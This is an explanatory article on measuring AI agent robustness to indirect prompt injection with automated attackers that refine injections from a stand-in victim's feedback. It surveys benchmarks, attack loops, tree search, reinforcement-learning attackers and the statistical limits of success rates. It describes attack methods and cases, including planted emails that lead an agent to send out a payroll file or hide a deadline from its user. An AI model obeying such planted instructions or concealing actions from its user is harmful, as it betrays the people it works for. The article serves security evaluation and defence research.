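# Using a proxy attacker with victim feedback to evaluate agent security: what the method can and cannot establish

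## Background: agents, prompt injection and attack success rates

Evaluation with a proxy attacker and victim feedback is a method for measuring how well an AI agent resists hostile input. The evaluator builds an automated attacker, usually a language model, and lets it practise on a stand-in for the agent. After each try, the attacker receives some information about how the stand-in reacted and uses it to revise the attack. The evaluator then reports the share of attacks that succeed. OpenAI uses attackers of this kind to look for weaknesses in its own products, and academic researchers use them to test proposed defences.

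### Agents and indirect prompt injection

An agent is a language model that uses tools such as email, a browser or a shell to carry out a user's task. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, permissions and filters.

Suppose Dana, who manages the office of a small firm, has an email assistant that can read her inbox, open her files and send messages. She asks it to summarise her unread mail. One message, sent by a stranger, looks like a supplier's delivery notice but contains a passage telling the assistant to forward the firm's payroll file to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the stranger gets the file without needing Dana's password.

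The stranger's message is an indirect prompt injection, which is a set of instructions planted in content the agent reads and meant to make it serve the attacker instead of the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it on several systems, including Bing's chatbot. The paper listed email as a delivery route, along with web pages and code repositories. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, calls the same kind of attack "agent hijacking" in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

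The weakness comes from how a language model takes in text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that the harness joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the output of every tool into one continuous sequence. Only markers in that sequence show where each part came from. Nothing in the model's architecture separates the stranger's email from Dana's request, and developers have trained the model to follow instructions.

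Dana's case is invented but plausible. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's automated attacker found against its browser agent. There was a hostile email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

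Indirect prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which the users themselves try to get forbidden output from a model. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusal is a poor response to an injection, because the user's task is legitimate and the agent needs the data around the hostile passage to finish it. An assistant that stops work at the first suspicious email may protect the user's payroll file, but it doesn't produce the summary the user asked for. Evaluators therefore usually measure how much useful work the agent still does, as well as how often attacks succeed.

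### How a test scenario works

A test scenario has four parts: a user task, an injection point, an attacker goal and a success check. In Dana's case, the user task is to summarise the unread mail, and the injection point is the body of the stranger's message. The attacker's goal is to get the payroll file sent to the outside address. The success check could be a short program that afterwards searches the sent mail for a message to that address with that file attached.

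*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test environment that much of the later research uses. It simulates four domains: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and online banking. Each domain has its own tools and harmless dummy data, with placeholders for the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written something. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairing every task with every goal in the same domain gave 629 scenarios. By 2026, Hofer and colleagues counted more than 900 scenarios.

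After the agent has finished, AgentDojo runs fixed code to check the state of the environment, such as whether the agent sent an email or moved money. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to have another language model evaluate the transcript, because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the evaluating model too.

Checks on state have their own drawback, since they detect only the outcomes their authors specified. One attacker goal in the travel domain required the agent to book an expensive hotel and email out the user's personal information. The recorded success rate was 0%, but the agent often did one of the two, and leaking the personal information alone would harm the user.

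*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a different criterion for success in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final message to the user. In one scenario, similar to Dana's, a user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message contains instructions for the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

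### Attack success rate, attempt budget and judge

The attack success rate is the share of attacks judged successful. It means little unless the evaluator states what counts as one attack and how many tries the attacker had.

Suppose an evaluator writes ten scenarios like Dana's, and the attacker makes twenty attempts on each. In six of the scenarios, exactly one attempt succeeds. The attack success rate is 60% if counted by scenario, but 3% (6 out of 200) if counted by attempt. Both conventions are in use. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes OpenAI's trained attacker, reports the percentage of test instances on which at least one attack succeeds. Dziemian and colleagues divide successful attacks by all attempts, and report rates between 0.5% and 8.5% for the 13 models in their competition. Rates calculated in these two ways are not directly comparable.

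For counting by scenario, write *s*(*i*, *j*) = 1 if try *j* on scenario *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails. With *n* scenarios and *k* tries on each, the rate is

ASR(*k*) = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ max { *s*(*i*, 1), …, *s*(*i*, *k*) }.

The number *k* is the attempt budget. Since one success is enough, the rate for a given series of tries cannot fall as *k* grows, and in practice it rises a good deal. When CAISI ran attacks for five attacker goals once each, the average success rate was 57%. Repeating each attack 25 times, unchanged, raised the average to 80%, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. An attacker that rewrites its text between tries also gains from a larger budget. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, but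 only 66% at the maximum budget.

The judge is the program, language model or person that decides whether an attack succeeded. AgentDojo uses a program. The Gray Swan competition mostly combined a program that compared the agent's actions with the forbidden one and a language model that scored the final message for concealment. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the criterion it applies. The evaluator wants to know whether something undesirable happened, but the success rate is an average of the judge's verdicts, which are often imperfect.

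### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to test an agent is to insert each injection from a known list and count how many succeed. Researchers call these attacks static because the list is the same for every agent and nobody revises it when an attack fails. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the injection based on the defence or on earlier failures.

An attacker can be adaptive in two ways, which He and colleagues name separately. A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows how the defence works, while an "iterative-adaptive" attacker queries the agent repeatedly and changes the attack based on what comes back. A real adversary may do both, but an evaluator can give the proxy attacker either advantage alone.

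Static tests became much less credible in October 2025, when *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, adapted its attacks to each defence and gave them ample computing power. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The team used existing kinds of method, including automated search, reinforcement learning (training an attacker by rewarding it for success) and a competition among human attackers.

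To test defences against prompt injection in agents, Nasr and colleagues ran a static AgentDojo template and their own automated search on the same 80 scenarios. The search could query the agent up to 800 times per scenario. The results below are for agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

| Defence | How it works | Static template | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% |
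| Spotlighting | Delimiters set trusted and untrusted text apart | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The harness repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | A separate model screens for injections | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | A separate model screens for injections | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | A second run with a dummy task exposes suspicious actions | 0% | 89% |

PIGuard held out better than the other defences, but the adaptive search still succeeded against it in 71% of scenarios. The static results alone would suggest that PIGuard and MELON had solved the problem. The most informative results are for another model, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The static template scored 0% against it with or without a defence, so it could not distinguish between the set-ups, while the adaptive search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios depending on the set-up.

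Results against MELON also give a rough idea of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search reached an attack success rate of 76% without information about MELON and 95% when the attacker knew the full design, so repeated attempts accounted for most of the success in this case.

Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why small static attack sets mislead. Many defences use known attacks in their design or training, so a good score on similar attacks may only show overfitting. Attackers can also phrase a request in endlessly many ways, so real attacks will differ from those in the set.

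The researchers followed each defence's own test procedure where they could, and they warn against ranking the defences by the resulting numbers. They left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks could not have worked against them. They showed that a near-zero attack success rate on a static test is weak evidence of security, but they did not show that no defence can work.

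CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and tested them on user tasks that were not used in development. The success rate was 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks had success rates of up to 50% against defences where static attacks rarely succeeded.

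*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) found that most evaluations still used a fixed attack strategy. Some researchers who rely on static tests now limit their claims accordingly. *RAISED* (2026), for example, leaves robustness to adaptive attacks as an open question. Using static tests within those limits seems reasonable, since Dana's firm can use one to check whether the assistant resists injections already in circulation.

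### The two substitutions

Testing an agent against adaptive attacks requires an attacker that can adapt and a victim for it to adapt to. The method uses a proxy attacker in place of real adversaries, whose skill and patience the evaluator cannot observe, and a stand-in victim in place of the target, the deployed agent whose security is being evaluated. Victim feedback is the information the attacker gets from the stand-in after each attempt. It can range from a simple pass or fail to the stand-in's full reasoning and actions.

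How much the stand-in matters depends on how close it is to the target, and there are three cases to keep apart.

The evaluator lets a substitute attacker practise on Dana's actual assistant, sending it message after message and watching what it does. Nasr and colleagues did this with a reinforcement-learning attacker, which interacted directly with the defended system, received its output and a score, and tried again.

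The evaluator can let the attacker practise on a copy of the agent, which runs the same model in a sandbox with a made-up inbox and as much of the real harness as possible. OpenAI does something like this for its browser agent. The attacker proposes an injection, a simulator runs the agent on it, and the attacker gets back a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions before choosing a final version. The value of this practice depends on how closely the copy matches the real assistant. For example, if Dana's assistant has a mail filter that the sandbox lacks, the attacker has practised on a weaker system.

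An evaluator with no access to the vendor's model (the target), or too little to run thousands of attempts, can train the attacker on a stand-in model and then use the finished attacks on the target. The transfer rate is the share of attacks successful on the stand-in that also succeed on the target without changes. This rate can be very low. Hofer and colleagues found that injections optimised on small open models did not carry over to OpenAI's GPT-5.

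"Proxy attacker with victim feedback" describes the method but is not an established name for it. The nearest wording is probably in *SecOPD* (2026), where an attacker model learns from "black-box victim feedback", meaning the attacker sees the victim's responses but not its internal workings. Papers mostly name the method's parts. OpenAI and Wallace et al. call the automated search for attacks "automated red teaming". *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) calls the stand-in a "surrogate model", *PINA* (2026) calls it a "surrogate simulator", and *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) calls it a "shadow agent".

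Chouldechova and colleagues call an attack direct if it was built using the system under test, and a transfer attack if it was built using a different model. A copy of the target doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it can use the same model but have a different system prompt, tools or filters.

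## How an automated attacker learns from a victim's responses

Automated attackers all work by repeatedly trying an injection and revising it. They differ in how much they see, how many versions of an injection they develop at once and where they store what they have learned.

### The attack loop

```
history = []
repeat up to k times:
    injection = attacker.propose(goal, scenario, history)
    response  = stand_in.run(user_task, injection)
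    feedback  = score(response, goal)
    add (injection, response, feedback) to history
    if feedback is good enough: stop
final  = best injection in history
result = judge(target.run(user_task, final))
```

The attacker model proposes an injection based on its goal, some description of the scenario and the history of earlier attempts. The harness inserts the injection, and the stand-in carries on with the user's task. A program or another language model then scores the response. In the simplest designs, learning just means adding the attempt and its outcome to the attacker's prompt for the next proposal. The loop ends when an attack works or the budget runs out, and some attackers also stop after several attempts without progress.

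The last two lines are the commitment, where the attacker settles on one injection and the evaluator runs it again, because a success during practice may have been luck. Hofer and colleagues run every finished injection six more times. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) omits this rerun, so the first success during practice ends the contest and counts as the result.

Here is how three rounds might go against Dana's email assistant. The attacker practises on a copy of the assistant with a made-up inbox, and sees the copy's replies, tool calls and reasoning.

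- **Round one.** The attacker writes a delivery notice containing a blunt order to forward the payroll file. The copy summarises the mail and warns that one message includes a suspicious instruction. Its reasoning shows that the order stood out because nothing else in the email concerned payroll.
- **Round two.** The attacker rewrites the email so that the request seems to belong to the business it describes. The copy opens the payroll file but sends nothing, because it doesn't recognise the outside address.
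- **Round three.** The attacker keeps what worked and changes only the part about the address. The copy sends the file, and the success check finds the message in the sent mail. The attacker commits to this version, and the evaluator tries it on the target.

Each revision deals with a particular obstacle. An attacker that received only two failure results could not have detected that round two came much closer to succeeding than round one, and might have discarded the better version.

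### Tree search

Revising a single version of an attack can reach a point where further changes don't improve it, so tree search develops several versions at once and drops the weaker ones. Hofer and colleagues adapted Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a search method from jailbreaking research, to agents in AgentDojo.

The method uses three language models. An attacker model writes the injections, a target model runs the agent under attack, and an evaluator model scores each response from 1 to 10. The attacker practises directly on the agent that the researchers want to measure, with no separate stand-in.

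The search starts from three separate first attempts. The attacker then branches by writing three variations of each surviving version. The harness runs them all, the evaluator model scores them, and the search prunes all but the eight with the highest scores. The search goes up to five levels deep, so it tests at most roughly a hundred versions per scenario. It stops early if a version's average score passes a set threshold.

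Each branch has its own conversation history, so the attacker revises each version based on what happened to earlier versions in that branch. After every attempt, the attacker receives the score, the agent's full written response, any tool calls the agent made, and standard advice that depends on the score. The original TAP threw out off-topic candidates before trying them, but Hofer and colleagues dropped that step because it didn't help with injections.

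The evaluator model scores only the agent's first response, based on how strongly the agent seems to intend to pursue the attacker's goal. An assistant that says it will forward the payroll file would therefore get a high score even if it later fails to attach the file. Unlike a yes-or-no result, this score rewards partial progress, but a high score doesn't mean the attack succeeded, and the evaluator model's scores are often too high. For their final results, Hofer and colleagues instead use AgentDojo's fixed checks on the state of the environment.

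One experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the attacker and ran four independent searches for each of 80 scenarios. The average attack success rate was 44.6% against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 4.5% against GPT-5. The searches also found different kinds of attack for the two victims. Against Qwen3-4B, a generic claim of authority often worked within the first two candidates. As a victim, GPT-5 mostly ignored such claims, and the injections that succeeded against it looked like ordinary content for the task. It also tended to ask the user for more details instead of acting, which stopped many attacks.

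In these searches the attacker knew exactly what the user would ask, while a stranger writing to Dana would have to guess. So Hofer and colleagues also tested a "task-universal" search, which looks for wording that the attacker can wrap around any goal. The attacker tries each version on 18 combinations of user task and attacker goal, and gets back the average score and success rate. Against GPT-5, the average success rate was almost the same as before, at 4.7%, but at least one of the four searches produced a working attack in 30% of scenarios, compared with about 14% when the attacker knew the task. None of the universal attacks worked against GPT-5 in the travel domain, which was not used in the search.

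The loop can also fail at the proposal step, because developers train many models to refuse to write attacks. Some attacker models in this experiment returned nothing, and some wrote injections that included an open warning to the victim not to trust the injected text. With GPT-5 mini as the attacker, these problems fell from about 47% of outcomes to about 23% after the researchers changed its instructions and had the evaluator model give refusals the lowest score.

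### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser agent

Tree search does not change the attacker model, so nothing learned in one scenario carries over to the next. OpenAI built an automated attacker to test its Atlas browser agent. The attacker revises each attack in response to feedback, and reinforcement learning over many attacks adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to use approaches that succeeded.

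The shorter cycle takes place during the attacker's reasoning. After each run in OpenAI's simulator, the attacker uses the record of the browser agent's reasoning and actions to revise the injection. It repeats this several times before it chooses a final attack.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning for its attacker because the method can cope with rewards that are rare and late. The harms OpenAI wanted to find, such as sending an email or moving money on a user's behalf, can take many steps, and the attacker learns only at the end whether its plan worked. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attackers produced simple failures, such as a particular phrase or a single unintended tool call. The company says its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not come up in its human red-teaming campaign. OpenAI's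 announcement is evidence of what such an attacker can find, but it gives no success rates.

OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning traces to outside users, but its own attacker can read them. The company believes this advantage raises the odds of finding weaknesses before real adversaries do. The same access may also make the attacker stronger than any adversary the agent will meet.

Wallace and colleagues describe the mechanics more fully for GPT-Red, OpenAI's later attacker. GPT-Red writes a candidate injection to a file and calls a tool that tests it. The tool inserts the text at a fixed position in the victim's work, runs the victim from there and returns the result. The result can include the victim's whole trajectory, comments from judge models and token log-likelihoods, which measure how probable each piece of the victim's output was. GPT-Red can also write code that generates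 many variants of an attack and tests them in turn.

In training, only the final attack earns a reward. OpenAI discards the practice runs, so the attacker can use some of them to find out how the victim behaves. In one exercise, GPT-Red used a series of queries to narrow down a secret PIN. An attack that breaks the rules, for instance by exceeding a length limit, earns no reward even if it works.

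Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-Red against a real AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. They first gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

### Written memory

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that training an attacker with reinforcement learning usually takes tens of thousands of queries to the victim, and that the resulting attackers often do poorly against new models. The paper's system, PIMiner, leaves the attacker model unchanged and stores its experience as written notes.

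PIMiner's notes have three levels. For the current scenario, it records every injection tried so far, what the victim did, whether the attack worked and the attacker's own analysis. A short summary carries over lessons from other scenarios in the same batch. A long-term library describes attack strategies, the models and tasks they suit, and the conditions under which they fail. Loading the whole library for every attempt would use too many resources, so a separate model picks up to three relevant strategies for each scenario. After each batch, another model revises the library. If a strategy keeps failing on some type of task, that model narrows the strategy's description.

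Wang and colleagues built the library using eight combinations of test set and victim model, then froze it and tested it on four victims that PIMiner had not attacked while building it. The attacker had ten tries per scenario. The library and the batch summary together raised the average success rate by 19.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and by 17.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with an attacker that had memory of only the current scenario. The test set had 21 scenarios, so these figures are rough. Stored strategies may also matter less as attackers improve, since *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* found that a ready-made database of strategies helped weaker attackers more than stronger ones.

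### What the attacker gets to see

In round two of Dana's example, the copy opened the payroll file but didn't send it. The table shows what the attacker would have learned after that round from each level of feedback, from least to most detailed, and whether an attacker outside the company could have had the same information.

| Level of feedback | What the attacker learns after round two | Could an outsider have it? |
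|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The attack failed | Sometimes: a stolen file arrives in the attacker's mailbox, but a deleted one leaves no sign |
| Graded score | 6 out of 10 | Yes, if the outsider can see output to score |
| Diagnosed failure type | Partial success: the file was opened but not sent | Yes, on the same condition |
| Visible output | The summary written for Dana and, in some products, the list of tool calls | Yes, on the outsider's own account or copy, but not from Dana's session |
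| Hidden reasoning | Why the copy didn't send the file | Rarely for closed models, but often for open ones |

Scores and diagnoses contain less information than the output they summarise, but they spare the attacker from interpreting it. Many designs provide both the output and an assessment of it. In *SecPO* (2026), for example, the attacker sees the victim's response to each attempt, along with a critic model's score from 1 to 10, explanation of the outcome and suggested changes.

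*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses how each failed attempt went wrong. After every attempt, a set of rules checks whether the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted, whether its reply contains words that signal refusal or suspicion, and whether the expected side effects occurred. The rules then assign one of four labels: success, partial, detected or ignored. They are accompanied by a written explanation that states, for example, which steps the agent completed or which words gave the attack away.

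The labels matter because different failures call for different repairs, such as a better disguise for a detected attack or a fix to the failed step for a partial success. IterInject passes the current injection, its diagnosis and the full history to a model that writes the next version. It also learns across attacks. Each new attack starts from a stored template, and the system tries the templates with the best record first. After every few templates, it identifies the most common type of failure and writes a new template to address it. If most attempts were partial successes, for instance, the new template combines the parts that worked.

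An outsider could do all of this. The attacker in Chen and colleagues' experiments controls one piece of external content and sees the agent's visible actions, but not the system prompt, the user's request or the model's internal workings. They tested the method on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the model MiniMax-M2.1 in a sandbox that approved the agent's actions automatically. The full method succeeded on five of nine targets, while a disguise written without feedback succeeded on one. On the three targets that involved writing or changing files, the full method achieved at most partial success.

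A real adversary would need a system to practise on. Wang and colleagues argue that getting one is realistic, because the code of many production agents is public and an outsider can build a close simulation. Some closed products also show users the agent's tool calls and short summaries of its work. During training, PIMiner's attacker sees the victim's output at every step, but during testing it sees only the final output and whether the attack succeeded.

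More access to the victim model doesn't always produce better attacks. Hofer and colleagues also tested GCG, which needs the victim's weights. It chooses the attack text piece by piece using gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output. Its success rate against Qwen3-4B was 23.0%, about half that of the tree search, which saw only responses. Choosing the replacement pieces at random worked about as well as following the gradients. For an attacker that is itself a language model, a readable account of what went wrong seems more useful than precise numbers from inside the victim.

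### How much feedback adds

Jain and colleagues measured how attackers' success grows over repeated rounds. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios in which the victim performs a job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls part of the input. The victim has no tools and only produces text, which a program scores. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and victim, with five contests for every pairing in every scenario, or 945 in all. In each contest, the attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw its earlier inputs, the victim's responses and the scoring program's feedback.

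| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 as victim | GPT-5.4 as victim | Gemini 2.5 Pro as victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after one round would have found almost no successful attacks. The success rate was still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues stopped to save compute. Their ICML 2026 abstract gives slightly higher success rates for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

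The low starting point is partly due to the design, because the researchers revised the scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. The table also combines two effects, since an attacker with 15 rounds has both more chances and more information.

To separate the effect of feedback from the effect of repeated tries, Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. Every attacker had 15 tries, but only half of them could see their earlier attempts and the victim's replies. Attackers with this history won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none. In two of the 13, the victim had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, so 11 is a fairer count. The sample is small, and the true success rate without history could still be nearly 10%, but the gap is too large for chance to explain.

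Wallace and colleagues found the same pattern on a different task, in which the attacker tries to make a model break its system or developer instructions. They compared independent attempts with a sequence of attempts in which the attacker could learn from each result. For the same number of queries, the sequence succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

Feedback has less time to help when the attacker gets only a few tries. *CoER* (2026) tested an attacker that had at most three injections per case, with the small open model Qwen3.5-9B as the victim. The attacker succeeded 38.75% of the time with full feedback and 29.57% with none. Withholding only the earlier attempts lowered the rate by about 3 percentage points, and withholding only the victim's latest behaviour lowered it by about 2. The attacker still succeeded about 36% of the time when it received history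 from unrelated tasks, so much of the 9-point gap between full feedback and none can't come from information about the case at hand. The attacker may have learned to rely on having a history during training, and so performed worse without one.

Richer feedback matters most when successes are rare. If every attempt fails, a pass-or-fail signal doesn't show the attacker which attempts came close. *Learning to Inject* (2026) trained attackers by reinforcement learning on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with and without a feedback model that compares attempts to provide a finer signal. The feedback model raised the success rate from 25.00% to 36.57% against GPT-5 nano, and from 95.14% to 97.69% against GPT-4.1 nano, which was much easier to attack.

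History also helps more when an attack has several steps. Chen and colleagues removed parts of IterInject in turn and tested each version on InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark, with Qwen3.5-27B as the victim. Giving the attacker the full history raised the success rate from 66.7% to 69.2% for attacks that required a single harmful action, and from 34.4% to 60.2% for attacks that had to find private data and then send it out, as in Dana's case. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history lets the attacker keep track of which steps have already worked.

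There is less evidence on whether seeing the victim's hidden chain of thought helps the attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports that attacks are stronger with this access, which supports OpenAI's decision to give it to its attacker.

The victim's memory matters as well as the attacker's. In Jain and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker remembers every round, while the victim starts each one in a fresh session. In a separate test on three scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker, the success rate was 57.4% against victims with no memory and 31.5% against victims that could see the earlier rounds. It fell to 14.8% when the researchers also rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing conversation. Each rate comes from only 54 contests. If the assistant at Dana's firm remembers nothing between sessions, a stranger whose email fails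 on Monday can send a better one on Tuesday, and the assistant will have no record of the first attempt unless the old email is still in the inbox.

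## What the measured success rate estimates, and which conclusions follow

An attack success rate describes a finished set of test runs, but readers usually want to know something else, such as what will happen when Dana's assistant opens next month's mail. Chouldechova and colleagues use ideas from statistics and social science to work out when a rate supports such a conclusion. Their running example is jailbreaking, but the framework applies to agents with little change.

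### The quantity behind the rate

Suppose that in a trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. These percentages are facts about those patients. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is inferring something about future patients, whose survival rates the trial only estimates. Statisticians call the unknown quantity being estimated the estimand.

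For an attack success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand through a "probabilistic threat model" with three parts:

- The success criteria *s* state which behaviour counts as harm. In Dana's case, it might be that the payroll file reaches anyone outside the firm.
- The goal distribution *D* describes what attackers want and how often, for example how many are after payroll data and how many after passwords.
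- The conditions *C* cover what the attacker knows, controls and can spend. Dana's stranger controls one email and doesn't know what she will ask the assistant to do.

Adapted to an agent and an attacker with *k* tries per goal, the estimand is

α = P( max { *s*(*R*₁; *g*), …, *s*(*R*ₖ; *g*) } = 1 ), with *g* drawn from *D* under conditions *C*.

Here *g* is an attacker goal and *R*ⱼ is what the agent does on try *j*. So α is the probability that the attacker achieves a randomly drawn goal at least once in *k* tries. The evaluator cannot observe α directly, so they estimate it using a finite list of goals in place of *D* and a judge *J* in place of *s*.

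The framework also separates the target, *L*, which is the system under test, from the stand-in victim, *L*₀, which is used to build the attacks. The two are the same only if the attacker practises on Dana's actual assistant. It is safest to treat a sandboxed copy as a separate system until someone has checked that its differences from the live assistant don't matter. A success rate measured on *L*₀ is an estimate for *L*₀, and it becomes evidence about *L* only if the evaluator reruns the attacks on *L* or has good reason to think the two systems would react alike.

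In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present an automated attacker that works through a catalogue of injection techniques. They report that its success rate against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 is 20% to 50% higher than those of three recent rivals. It broke six scenarios and the rivals broke four or five, from a sample of at most 97. The reported percentages are true of those runs, but a lead of one or two scenarios is very weak evidence of which attacker would do better on a new sample.

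### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two estimands be worth comparing. Comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another would fail this test, however many patients took part.

Some published attack research compares success rates that measure different things. One jailbreaking paper reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG, the gradient-based attack, and concluded that its method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method had picked the best of 392 responses for each harmful request, while GCG got a single response. A larger sample wouldn't make the two rates comparable.

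The other condition, measurement validity, requires each rate to accurately measure its own estimand. Either the goals or the judge can cause this to fail. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten "harmful" requests about political activities from a published test set, and only one clearly broke the OpenAI policy it was meant to break. A high success rate on such requests is little evidence of danger. The equivalent for Dana's assistant would be an attacker goal that she wouldn't mind, such as adding a public holiday to her calendar.

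The choice of judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. In another jailbreaking study that the paper cites, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, so Haiku looked safer than Sonnet only under the rule-based judge.

### Five conclusions and their premises

People draw at least five conclusions from tests with a proxy attacker. The conclusions depend on different premises, and a test that supports one may provide almost no evidence for another.

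| Conclusion | Premises |
|---|---|
| This agent can be broken | The attack succeeded on the target itself. The judge was right about that case. A real adversary could put the same text in the same place. |
| This attacker breaks the agent at rate *x* | The evaluator measured the rate on the target, with a stated budget and unit of counting. The scenarios represent a stated range of goals, and there are enough of them. The judge's errors are small or corrected for. |
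| Agent A is safer than agent B | Both rates estimate the same quantity. The judge is equally accurate for both agents. The attacker suits both equally well, and other attackers would give the same order. Both agents are able to do what the attacker wants. |
| A fix helped | Nothing else about the agent changed. The attacker had a chance to adapt to the fix. The drop is larger than chance variation, and the agent still does its work. |
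| The agent is secure | The stand-in is faithful, the attacker is as strong as real ones, the budget is sufficient, the judge misses nothing, and the scenarios cover deployment. |

Some researchers deliberately limit their claims to a particular attacker's success rate. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) tests "sleeper" attacks, in which planted instructions take effect later. The researchers refined their attack templates on one model, MiniMax-M2 (*L*₀ in the notation above), using at most five cases and three rounds for each combination of attack strategy and agent state. They then applied the templates unchanged to 1,896 other test cases on every model, where each model other than MiniMax-M2 is an *L*. The paper limits its claim to the success rate of these specified attacks, which is appropriate for this design, and states that an adaptive search for further templates could give different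 results.

### From failed attacks to a secure agent

The most tempting conclusion is that an agent is secure because the attacks failed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is a recent example. It reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios, and its headline draws the hopeful conclusion. Written out in full, the argument from a proxy attacker's failure to the security of the target looks like this:

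1. The proxy attacker failed against the stand-in.
2. The target reacts to attacks as the stand-in does.
3. The attacker is at least as strong as the adversaries the target will face.
4. It had enough tries.
5. The judge would have recognised any success.
6. The scenarios cover the situations the target will meet.
7. Therefore, the target is secure.

Line 1 is the observation, and everything between it and the conclusion is an assumption that can fail.

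The stand-in needs to respond to attacks much as the target does. If it is harder to attack than the target, the attacker can fail during practice and never discover that its early attempts would have worked on the real system. For example, the sandbox copy of Dana's assistant might ask for confirmation before sending a file, while the live version sends it straight away. If the stand-in is easier to attack, the attacker learns tricks that only work on weak systems. The GCG attacks that Hofer and colleagues optimised on small open models worked less than 1% of the time on GPT-5, while their tree search broke it at least once in 30% of scenarios. The two experiments used different attack methods as well as different victims, but an evaluator who had seen only the first result would have badly overestimated GPT-5's robustness.

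In the same experiments, the measured success rate depended heavily on the strength of the attacker model. The average success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4% when the smaller GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-5 as the attacker in the task-universal search.

A capable attacker can also overlook a whole technique. An agent is only as robust as it is against the technique it handles worst, so a test that omits some techniques can overstate its robustness. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind's figures for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use a single technique, faking the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could in principle have found those attacks too, but it had used its attempts on other techniques. People may also find attacks that automated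 attackers miss. Nasr and colleagues report that, on a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors collectively succeeded every time.

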